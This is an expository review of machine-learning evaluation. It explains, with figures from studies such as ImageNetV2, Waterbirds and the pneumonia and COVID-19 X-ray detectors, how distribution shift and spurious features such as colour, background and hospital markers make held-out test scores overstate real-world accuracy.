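None of the five people's accuracy scores differed by more than a point between the two sets, while every model lost 5 to 8 points. Three of the people had reviewed labels for the test images at least six months earlier, but the other two had never seen the images and did just as well. With 1,000 images per set, each person's difference is uncertain by about 2 points, so people may have lost a little accuracy, but not as much as the models. The paper doesn't make clear which version of ImageNetV2 the images came from, so the models' losses can't be compared directly with the 11.7-point drop.

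This result is compatible with the lower selection frequencies. Workers who tick pictures in a grid of 48 may miss objects that a trained person finds, and the five participants spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. The new pictures can be harder for hurried workers and for models without being harder for someone who studies them. The participants were about equally accurate on both sets, so the drop isn't inevitable.

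### The old score as a forecast

The old scores overstate accuracy on new pictures even after the correction for the replica's bias. The correction estimates accuracy on new pictures selected as strictly as ImageNet's. Given the average gaps, a model that scores 78% on the old images would get about 74% on such pictures and about 66% on ImageNetV2 itself. The pictures in ImageNetV2 are still ordinary photographs with labels that the researchers checked by hand, and the models do misclassify more of them.

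People rarely have ten workers vet their photographs before using an image classifier. In Recht and colleagues' data, accuracy was 20.8 points lower on the unfiltered Flickr candidates than on the old images. Many of those candidates had wrong labels, so this gap overstates how hard the photographs are to classify.

*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) introduces LAIONet, a test set of web images selected using only their accompanying text. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on the ImageNet validation set. They lost another 5 to 10 points when each class was weighted by how often it occurs in the new collection, instead of equally. The paper attributes the drop to ImageNet's workers looking at the pictures before accepting them, which left the images within each class more alike. An ImageNet score therefore predicts accuracy on images that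 have passed a similar inspection.

### The lost MNIST digits

Researchers could replicate the test set much more closely for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed all 60,000 from the original government scans. They started from a two-paragraph description and some old code, then adjusted the cropping and resampling until their versions of the training digits matched the published ones almost pixel for pixel. A small network, LeNet5, had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on the reconstructions of the same digits, so the reconstruction has no noticeable effect on the error rate.

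The lost digits come from the same pool as the released ones, and no researcher could have tuned a model on them in the meantime. Error rates, in percent, were slightly higher on them for every method:

| Method | Released 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
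| LeNet5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best model tested | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use does make a test set less reliable, but far less than people had feared. Even this may overstate the effect of reuse. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 released digits, so if these happened to be slightly easy, every model's error rate would be too low. The released digits were also not a random sample of the full 60,000, because 48 Census Bureau employees wrote nearly half of the released ones. The nearest-neighbours method, which copies the labels of the most similar training digits and has little to tune, got worse by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet5.

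The ranking of the models hardly changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but the difference between them was well within the noise. Yadav and Bottou say the ranking is stable because researchers compare models on the same digits, so only the digits on which two models differ affect the comparison. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. The first alone misclassifies 40 digits, and the second alone misclassifies 10. This is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons planned in advance. A single classifier's error rate becomes unreliable after far fewer experiments. With 50 planned experiments, the interval for the first classifier is 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second classifier's error rate of 1.7%.

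### New SQuAD questions from four sources

The MNIST study keeps the source of the data fixed, and the ImageNet study can't fully separate a change in the data from other causes. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) compared data from the same source with data from different sources in one experiment. They used SQuAD, a reading test in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a human answer.

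The researchers built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. One used other Wikipedia articles from the list that SQuAD's creators had sampled from, with the text as it stood in mid-2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Paid workers wrote and answered the questions under nearly the same instructions as for SQuAD, and the passages had similar lengths. The researchers ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

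| Source of the passages | Average drop for models, F1 points | Average drop for people, F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control. The procedure nearly reproduces the old scores when the source stays the same, so it can't explain drops of 14 or 17 points on other sources. ImageNetV2 had no such control, which is why the matching error was hard to find.

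Miller and colleagues see no evidence of adaptive overfitting on SQuAD, though their Wikipedia results allow for a little. The slope of new scores against old was 0.92, and the best models lost more than the weaker ones. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while BiDAF, an older model, fell from 77.2 to 76.5. But human scores also fell by 2.7 points, about as much as XLNet's, and people had not tuned their answers to the old test set. The new reference answers may be less consistent, which would lower the most accurate models' scores most.

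Scores on SQuAD's public development set, which researchers use constantly to choose between models, also closely matched scores on its hidden test set. The three exceptions were models trained directly on the development set.

The drops on Reddit and Amazon varied widely between models. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF lost 21.0 points and a large version of the language model BERT lost 11.9. XLNet and a variant, XLNet-123, scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores. A test set from the original source would have shown almost none of these differences. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), the study's first author, John Miller, later judged this sensitivity to the source of the data a more serious problem for benchmarks than repeated use of a test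 set.

Miller and colleagues tried to explain the drops by reweighting the questions according to difficulty, much as Engstrom and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They measured difficulty by the type of answer, the difference in grammatical structure between the question and the sentence containing the answer, and the kind of reasoning needed. Answer type and grammatical structure each explained only a small part of the drops, and the kind of reasoning explained almost none.

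## Colour and other features shared by training and test data

A spurious feature predicts the label in the collected data but not under the conditions one cares about, as position did in the star-and-moon example. With coloured digits, one can calculate how well a model that relies on such a feature does on a held-out test.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of MNIST in which colour predicts the label better than shape does:

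1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour for a fixed share of the images.

The colour contradicts the label in 20% of examples in one training batch, 10% in a second batch of the same size, and 90% in a test batch. A rule that uses only the shape, and identifies it perfectly, is right 75% of the time in every batch, since a quarter of the labels contradict the shape. A rule that uses only the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training batches, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time in the test batch.

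Suppose a developer pools the two training batches and holds out a random part of them. On these held-out images, the colour rule scores about 85% and the shape rule about 75%. When the two rules give different labels, the colour rule is right about 65% of the time, so no other rule can be expected to beat it, even one that uses both features. A learner that minimises errors on this data should therefore ignore shape.

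The trained networks behaved much like these rules. The first column of the table gives the networks' accuracy on the training images, and all figures are percentages.

| Rule or model | Training batches | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network, greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
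| Network, invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |

The ordinary network's 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling for new images, so it must have memorised some of the random label flips. A held-out set would reveal this memorisation but not the network's reliance on colour. The 17.1% score means that the network followed the shape in only about one in nine of the images where shape and colour disagreed. If it did the same on new images from the training batches, it would score about 84%.

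Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses the difference between the two batches. Shape is equally reliable in both, while colour indicates the correct label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The method penalises a model if the best way to turn its internal features into a label differs between batches, which discourages reliance on colour. This works only if somebody has recorded which batch each image came from. The usual practice of shuffling the batches together before splitting loses that information.

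Nothing in the images shows that colour is the wrong feature to use. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version of the task in which colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and the method fails more visibly there. Colour is spurious in the original task because Arjovsky and colleagues chose to reverse the link between colour and label in the test data, and a model can't learn that from pooled data, however much there is.

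### Why a larger test set does not help

Colour predicts the label in the pooled batches, so the colour rule's population accuracy there is 85%. Adding test images only makes the estimate of that figure more precise. The standard error is 0.36 percentage points with 10,000 images and 0.036 with a million.

A larger test set can make a bad choice more likely. The shape rule has about a 3% chance of scoring higher than the colour rule by luck on 100 held-out images, but well under a one-in-a-million chance on 1,000. A developer who picks by held-out score but needs a model for digits with reversed colours is therefore slightly more likely to choose the shape rule, which is the better one for those digits, with the smaller test set.

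The colour rule's expected drop of 75 points consists entirely of the distribution gap, so hiding the test set or using it only once would not change the drop.

Collecting more data helps only if the new data break the link between the feature and the label. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large and varied datasets still contain many systematic biases, because many of these links exist in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so most new photographs of cows will also show grass. Testing on a few dozen randomly recoloured digits, however, would expose the colour rule.

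### Choosing the worse model

On held-out images, the ordinary network scores roughly ten points higher than the greyscale one, so a developer comparing the two would pick the ordinary network. After the reversal, it is 56 points worse.

In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), Hu, Sang and colleagues trained six networks to predict whether a face in a photograph was labelled male or female. In the training images, hair colour was correlated with the label. The researchers then tested the networks on held-out images with the same correlation and on images in which it had changed.

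| Network | Held-out images | Hair colour link changed |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 99.80 | 24.15 |
| ResNeXt50 | 99.41 | 37.52 |
| ResNet18 | 99.36 | 25.27 |
| AlexNet | 98.75 | 26.93 |
| SqueezeNet1.0 | 98.74 | 22.48 |
| VGG11 | 98.70 | 33.70 |

The network with the best held-out score came fifth on the changed images, and the one with the worst came second. ResNeXt50 did well on both, so the order was not simply reversed. The comparison covers only six networks, whose held-out scores differ by about one point, so the fair conclusion is that the held-out score was little help in choosing between them. All six scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so relying on hair colour led them to wrong answers.

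### Counterexamples in the test set

In 15% of the held-out coloured digits, the colour contradicts the label, and these images can be scored separately from the rest. The colour rule gets all of the matching images right and none of the contradicting ones, while the shape rule gets 75% of each group right. If both groups count equally, the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule 75%. This reverses their ranking without requiring any new images.

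In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used this kind of breakdown on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. The label and the background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

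A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The failure barely affects the average because the group is so rare. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images and the network gets 40% of them wrong, those errors lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

This network had also labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. It had evidently memorised those 56 while relying on the background for most new birds. So Waterbirds involves ordinary overfitting as well as a spurious feature, and the overfitting is concentrated in a group too small to affect the average.

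As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. They combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and with early stopping, both of which keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
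| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Of the two networks stopped early, the ordinary one has slightly better average accuracy, but it classifies only 6.7% of its worst group correctly, compared with 86.0% for the other network. The average alone gives no reason to prefer the other network.

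A random test set may also contain too few rare counterexamples to measure accuracy on them precisely. A random sample of 1,000 Waterbirds images would include about 12 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 12 images has an uncertainty of about ±28 points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced their test set, putting half of each kind of bird on each background, and weighted the groups as in the training data when calculating average accuracy. They could do this because they made the images themselves. With a random sample, reducing the uncertainty to ±5 points would take about 370 waterbirds on land, and so nearly 32,000 test images. A larger test set helps here if accuracy is measured separately for each group.

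Other datasets show similar gaps. On a collection of celebrity faces, the network recognised blond hair with 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in its worst group, and the rarest group was blond men. On sentence pairs, where a word such as "never" often goes with a contradiction, a language model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. The figures depend on the training settings. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives an accuracy of 98.1% with the groups in the same proportions as in training, 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally and 70.7% in the worst group.

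Someone has to identify the right groups first, though an approximate guess can be enough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with lipstick in the celebrity data and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups. It reached 86.7% when it used gender, and ordinary training reached 37.8%. But good accuracy in a rare group can also depend on which examples the group contains. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare Waterbirds group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably.

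If a feature and a class always occur together, the data contains no counterexamples. *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which every digit 2 is red. No grouping of that data can separate "2" from "red", and a model that uses red to identify 2s makes no errors on the held-out part that would reveal this.

### Why training favours such features

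Networks trained on the coloured digits rely on colour because it predicts the label better than shape does, but networks also prefer spurious features that predict the label no better than the intended one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature when all features were equally predictive, and on some synthetic datasets even when the simplest feature was less predictive than the others.

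Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested the role of simplicity by placing one picture above another. The bottom picture showed the object to classify, such as a coat or a dress. The top one was spurious but matched the label perfectly, for example a handwritten 0 for one class and a 1 for the other. After training a ResNet-18 on these pairs, they blanked out the top picture to test how well the network could classify the bottom one alone. They measured difficulty, given here in brackets, by how many layers a network needs before its classification of a picture settles. Fashion-MNIST contains clothes, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains Japanese characters.

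| Spurious picture (top) | Intended picture (bottom) | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy without top picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12 | 98.95 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95 | 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.91 | 98.30 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 99.97 | 50.48 |

The network did not use the spurious picture when it was harder to learn than the intended one. When the spurious picture was easier, the network learned nothing usable about the clothes or characters, and its accuracy fell to chance once the digit was removed. Held-out accuracy was slightly higher in these harmful cases. A spurious feature therefore does harm only if it is easier for the model to learn than the intended one, and the same feature can harm one kind of network but not another.

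The strength of the signal matters too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has only two inputs. The label y is +1 or −1. The intended input is β_c·y, and the spurious input is β_s·a, where a is also +1 or −1 and equals y with probability α. The spurious input dominates if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The left side is the average product of the spurious input and the label, and the right side is the same average for the intended input. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, it at first raises each input's weight in proportion to its average. With a link of 95%, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the spurious input dominates once it is about 1.1 times as strong as the intended one. With a link of 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong. In the experiments, the model's behaviour on the examples that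 break the link changed at this boundary.

Real networks show a comparable switch. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), MNIST images contained an extra pixel that revealed the label. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the network relied mainly on the digit while the pixel was faint, but shifted to the pixel as it became brighter. The preference for simple or strong features therefore helps when the intended feature is the stronger one. Yang and Dziugaite (2023) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that a spurious feature with little enough noise almost entirely determines a network's output on most examples, and that its influence is visible early in training.

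The amount of training data also shifts the balance. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The cost of a rule p, in bits, is

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose that reading shapes takes 10,000 more bits to describe than reading colours but saves 0.1 bits per label. Then colour is the cheaper rule up to 100,000 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

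Marty and colleagues tested this theory on coloured digits with an added watermark, a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image that was very informative but took many examples to learn. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. With little data they used a simple spurious feature, with more they used the shape, and with still more they could switch to a complex spurious feature specific to the training conditions. In the original coloured digits, colour is both simpler and more accurate than shape as a rule, so more data of the same kind never favours the shape.

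### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models also pick up spurious features from text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, which are fixed sequences of parts of speech. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same pattern.

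For a controlled test, they trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 factual statements in which each subject area had its own pattern. They worded the patterns neutrally, so that any of them could express any fact. Then they tested the models on facts in the usual pattern and in one from another subject area:

| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
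| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The largest model lost the most. It also gave the expected answer 93% of the time when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so those words barely affected its answers. The wording still had some effect, because accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers filled the pattern with random words.

The link between pattern and subject was artificially strong in this experiment. The effect varied on existing training data. When the pattern came from another area, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 85% to 48%, even with synonyms that preserved the meaning. Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy on a test of logical relations between sentences fell only from 84% to 81%. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* likewise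 found that models often but not always got worse when the share of spurious examples in their later training rose from 10% to 90%.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to such errors. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), spurious associations in training text lead language models to make the same mistakes consistently and with high confidence, and larger models still make them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found similar weaknesses in models that also take images. It tested 15 of them, including the best available at the time, and they frequently relied on spurious cues in real pictures.

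### Features that people cannot see

People can at least imagine checking for colour, background or sentence pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that images also contain predictive features that nobody would think of, because they are invisible. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
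2. For each training image, pick a class at random and change the pixels very slightly, until the network assigns the image to that class.
3. Give the image the new class as its label.
4. Train a second network on these images and labels, and test it on the ordinary, unaltered test set.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog but may be labelled "cat", and only the tiny changes connect it with cats. Yet the second network got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

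In a harder version of the experiment, the new labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The visible features were then consistently paired with the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would have called the dogs in the test set cats. The second network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% in the easier version of the experiment and 64.4% in the harder one.

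The second network could do this only because the invisible patterns also occur in the ordinary test images and predict their classes. A correct answer therefore counts the same in a held-out score whether the network used these patterns or recognised ears and tails. That is appropriate if the network will be used on unaltered photographs from the same source, but misleading if its images may contain small changes that remove or reverse the patterns, including changes too slight for a person to notice.

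The experiment shows that these features are enough for fairly good accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much a normally trained network relies on them. Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of the tiny changes that fool a network exploit weaknesses specific to that network rather than these features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the features are mixed up with ones people do recognise, including small, informative details such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

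## Shared biases that held-out tests missed in practice

Images from the same dataset tend to resemble each other in ways that have little to do with their labels. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured this with a game called Name That Dataset. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular object recognition datasets to guess which dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

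Some datasets contain street scenes and others single objects, which makes it easier to tell which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe often had small objects in front of them.

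They also trained classifiers to find images containing a car, using six datasets in turn, and tested each classifier on all six. Scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if the images with cars rank above those without. The average was 53.4 on held-out images from the classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the others. That comparison mixes up the classifier's weaknesses with the difficulty of the images. When the task was to find people, for example, the ImageNet classifier did better away from home (33.9) than at home (20.7), because some of the other datasets were easier. A fairer comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data:

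| Test images | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |

The classifier from the same dataset beats the average of the others on all six, so harder test images can't be the whole explanation.

Later datasets are much larger and come from all over the web, but they are no harder to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three collections: YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (web images with captions) and DataComp (images from a web crawl). The network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, where guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without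 a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With a small enough training set, the network memorised which sample each image came from, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. Like these samples, the training and test parts of a random split share the same dataset signature, so testing on the held-out part can't show whether a model depends on it.

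### What the signatures consist of

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks mostly detect the original resolution of the images. Collections differ in image size, and resizing an image to the standard 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave a network trained on the three collections 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels wide. It assigned 808 of them to DataComp, which has many images of about that size. When they shrank all the real images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, the network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%.

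Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, emphasize image content more. Their network identified which dataset an image came from with 82.0% accuracy when given the full image. Accuracy was still 63.8% for a classifier given only a one-sentence caption written by another model, and 69.8% for one given only a map of the types of objects and their locations. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

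A caption carries no resizing traces, so content must account for a good part of the signature. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue against this mainly because, when they sorted the images into three groups by content without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. But this method finds whichever groups are most distinct, so two collections with the same kinds of picture in quite different proportions might never form separate groups. A simple classifier trained with the dataset labels on the same content features reached 66.9%, although those features may also have kept some traces of resolution. The signature probably comes from both content and resizing.

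A signature does little harm if every class comes from every source in the same proportions, but it becomes a spurious feature when the source, or the way someone took the picture, predicts the label. *ConceptScope*, a tool by Choi and Lim (2025), searches for such links automatically and found objects in ImageNet that often appear with a class but that nobody had annotated. Some links are in parts of the image where few people would look. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified photographs from a face-recognition dataset far better than chance using only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the top left corner.

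### Hospital traces in chest X-rays

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, whose disease rates can differ widely. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. It tested the network on other patients from the same two institutions and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

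They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one separately. This is possible because recognising the hospital helps only when both are in the test set. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images did. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore has an AUC of about

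½ + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86,

if pairs from the same hospital count as half right. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A similar calculation accounts for the model's own score. In about 74% of the pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Both images are from Mount Sinai in 18% of pairs and from NIH in 6%. The remaining 2% pair an NIH pneumonia with a Mount Sinai image without it. Suppose a model always ranks Mount Sinai above NIH and ranks images within each hospital as well as the real model did. Its AUC is then

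0.74 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93.

So recognising the hospital is enough to explain why the combined score was higher than the separate ones. The hospital was also easy to recognise, since another network trained to do this was right on more than 99.9% of the held-out images from both places.

The combined held-out score of 0.931 was an overestimate of how well the model could read X-rays anywhere. Its score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, but that is no lower than its scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH, so there is little sign that it read Indiana's X-rays any worse. The Indiana score is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

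Other differences between the hospitals might have contributed. For example, most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labelling there counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

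| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, held-out images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the held-out images, so Indiana's X-rays were not noticeably harder. Unequal rates raised the held-out score whichever hospital had more pneumonia. They also seem to have made the model worse in Indiana, but the evidence is weaker because the intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

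Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction of the hospital it came from. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

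Data from a single hospital can contain similar traces. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

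### COVID-19 detectors

In early 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate these systems, called this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). As in Bassi and colleagues' example where every 2 is red, a network that recognises the source can then get every held-out image right without learning anything about the disease.

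DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their positive images came from an online repository, mostly of figures from scientific publications, and their negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset from two repositories in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting that images from one region would offer fewer shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues then tested networks trained on each dataset on the other:

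| Training data | AUC, held-out images | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing. The Spanish network lost even more. Its positive and negative images came from the same region but different periods, and the positives came from several hospitals while the negatives came from one.

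DeGrave and colleagues looked for shortcuts in two ways that don't require knowing them in advance. They mapped the pixels that most influenced a network's output, and they trained other networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The maps often highlighted left/right markers and the edges of the image. The altered images differed from the originals in the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but also in the markers and borders.

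They then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from above 99.9% to 98.7%, so the marker was not the only feature that mattered. Swapping random patches of the same size changed both probabilities far less. This is a single pair of images, but the swap is better evidence of cause than a map because it changed only the marker.

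Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, which suggests that excess complexity did not cause the drop. Another possible cause is that the two datasets defined a positive case differently. X-rays from publications probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But most of the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. The Spanish network then scored 0.973 on held-out images and 0.74 on the other dataset.

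Even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may be too high. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets, so testing on images from a new hospital may not reveal them either. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

### Camera traces in recent image models

Many systems now take their image features from a large pretrained model and train only a small classifier on top. The classifier can then use any traces of cameras or file formats in those features. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 pretrained models for such traces and found the strongest in models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. For some of these models, a simple classifier could use the features to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression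 an image had undergone, with more than 80% accuracy. Even with 95% of each photograph masked, a classifier could identify the camera's manufacturer from the features of every model of this type more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

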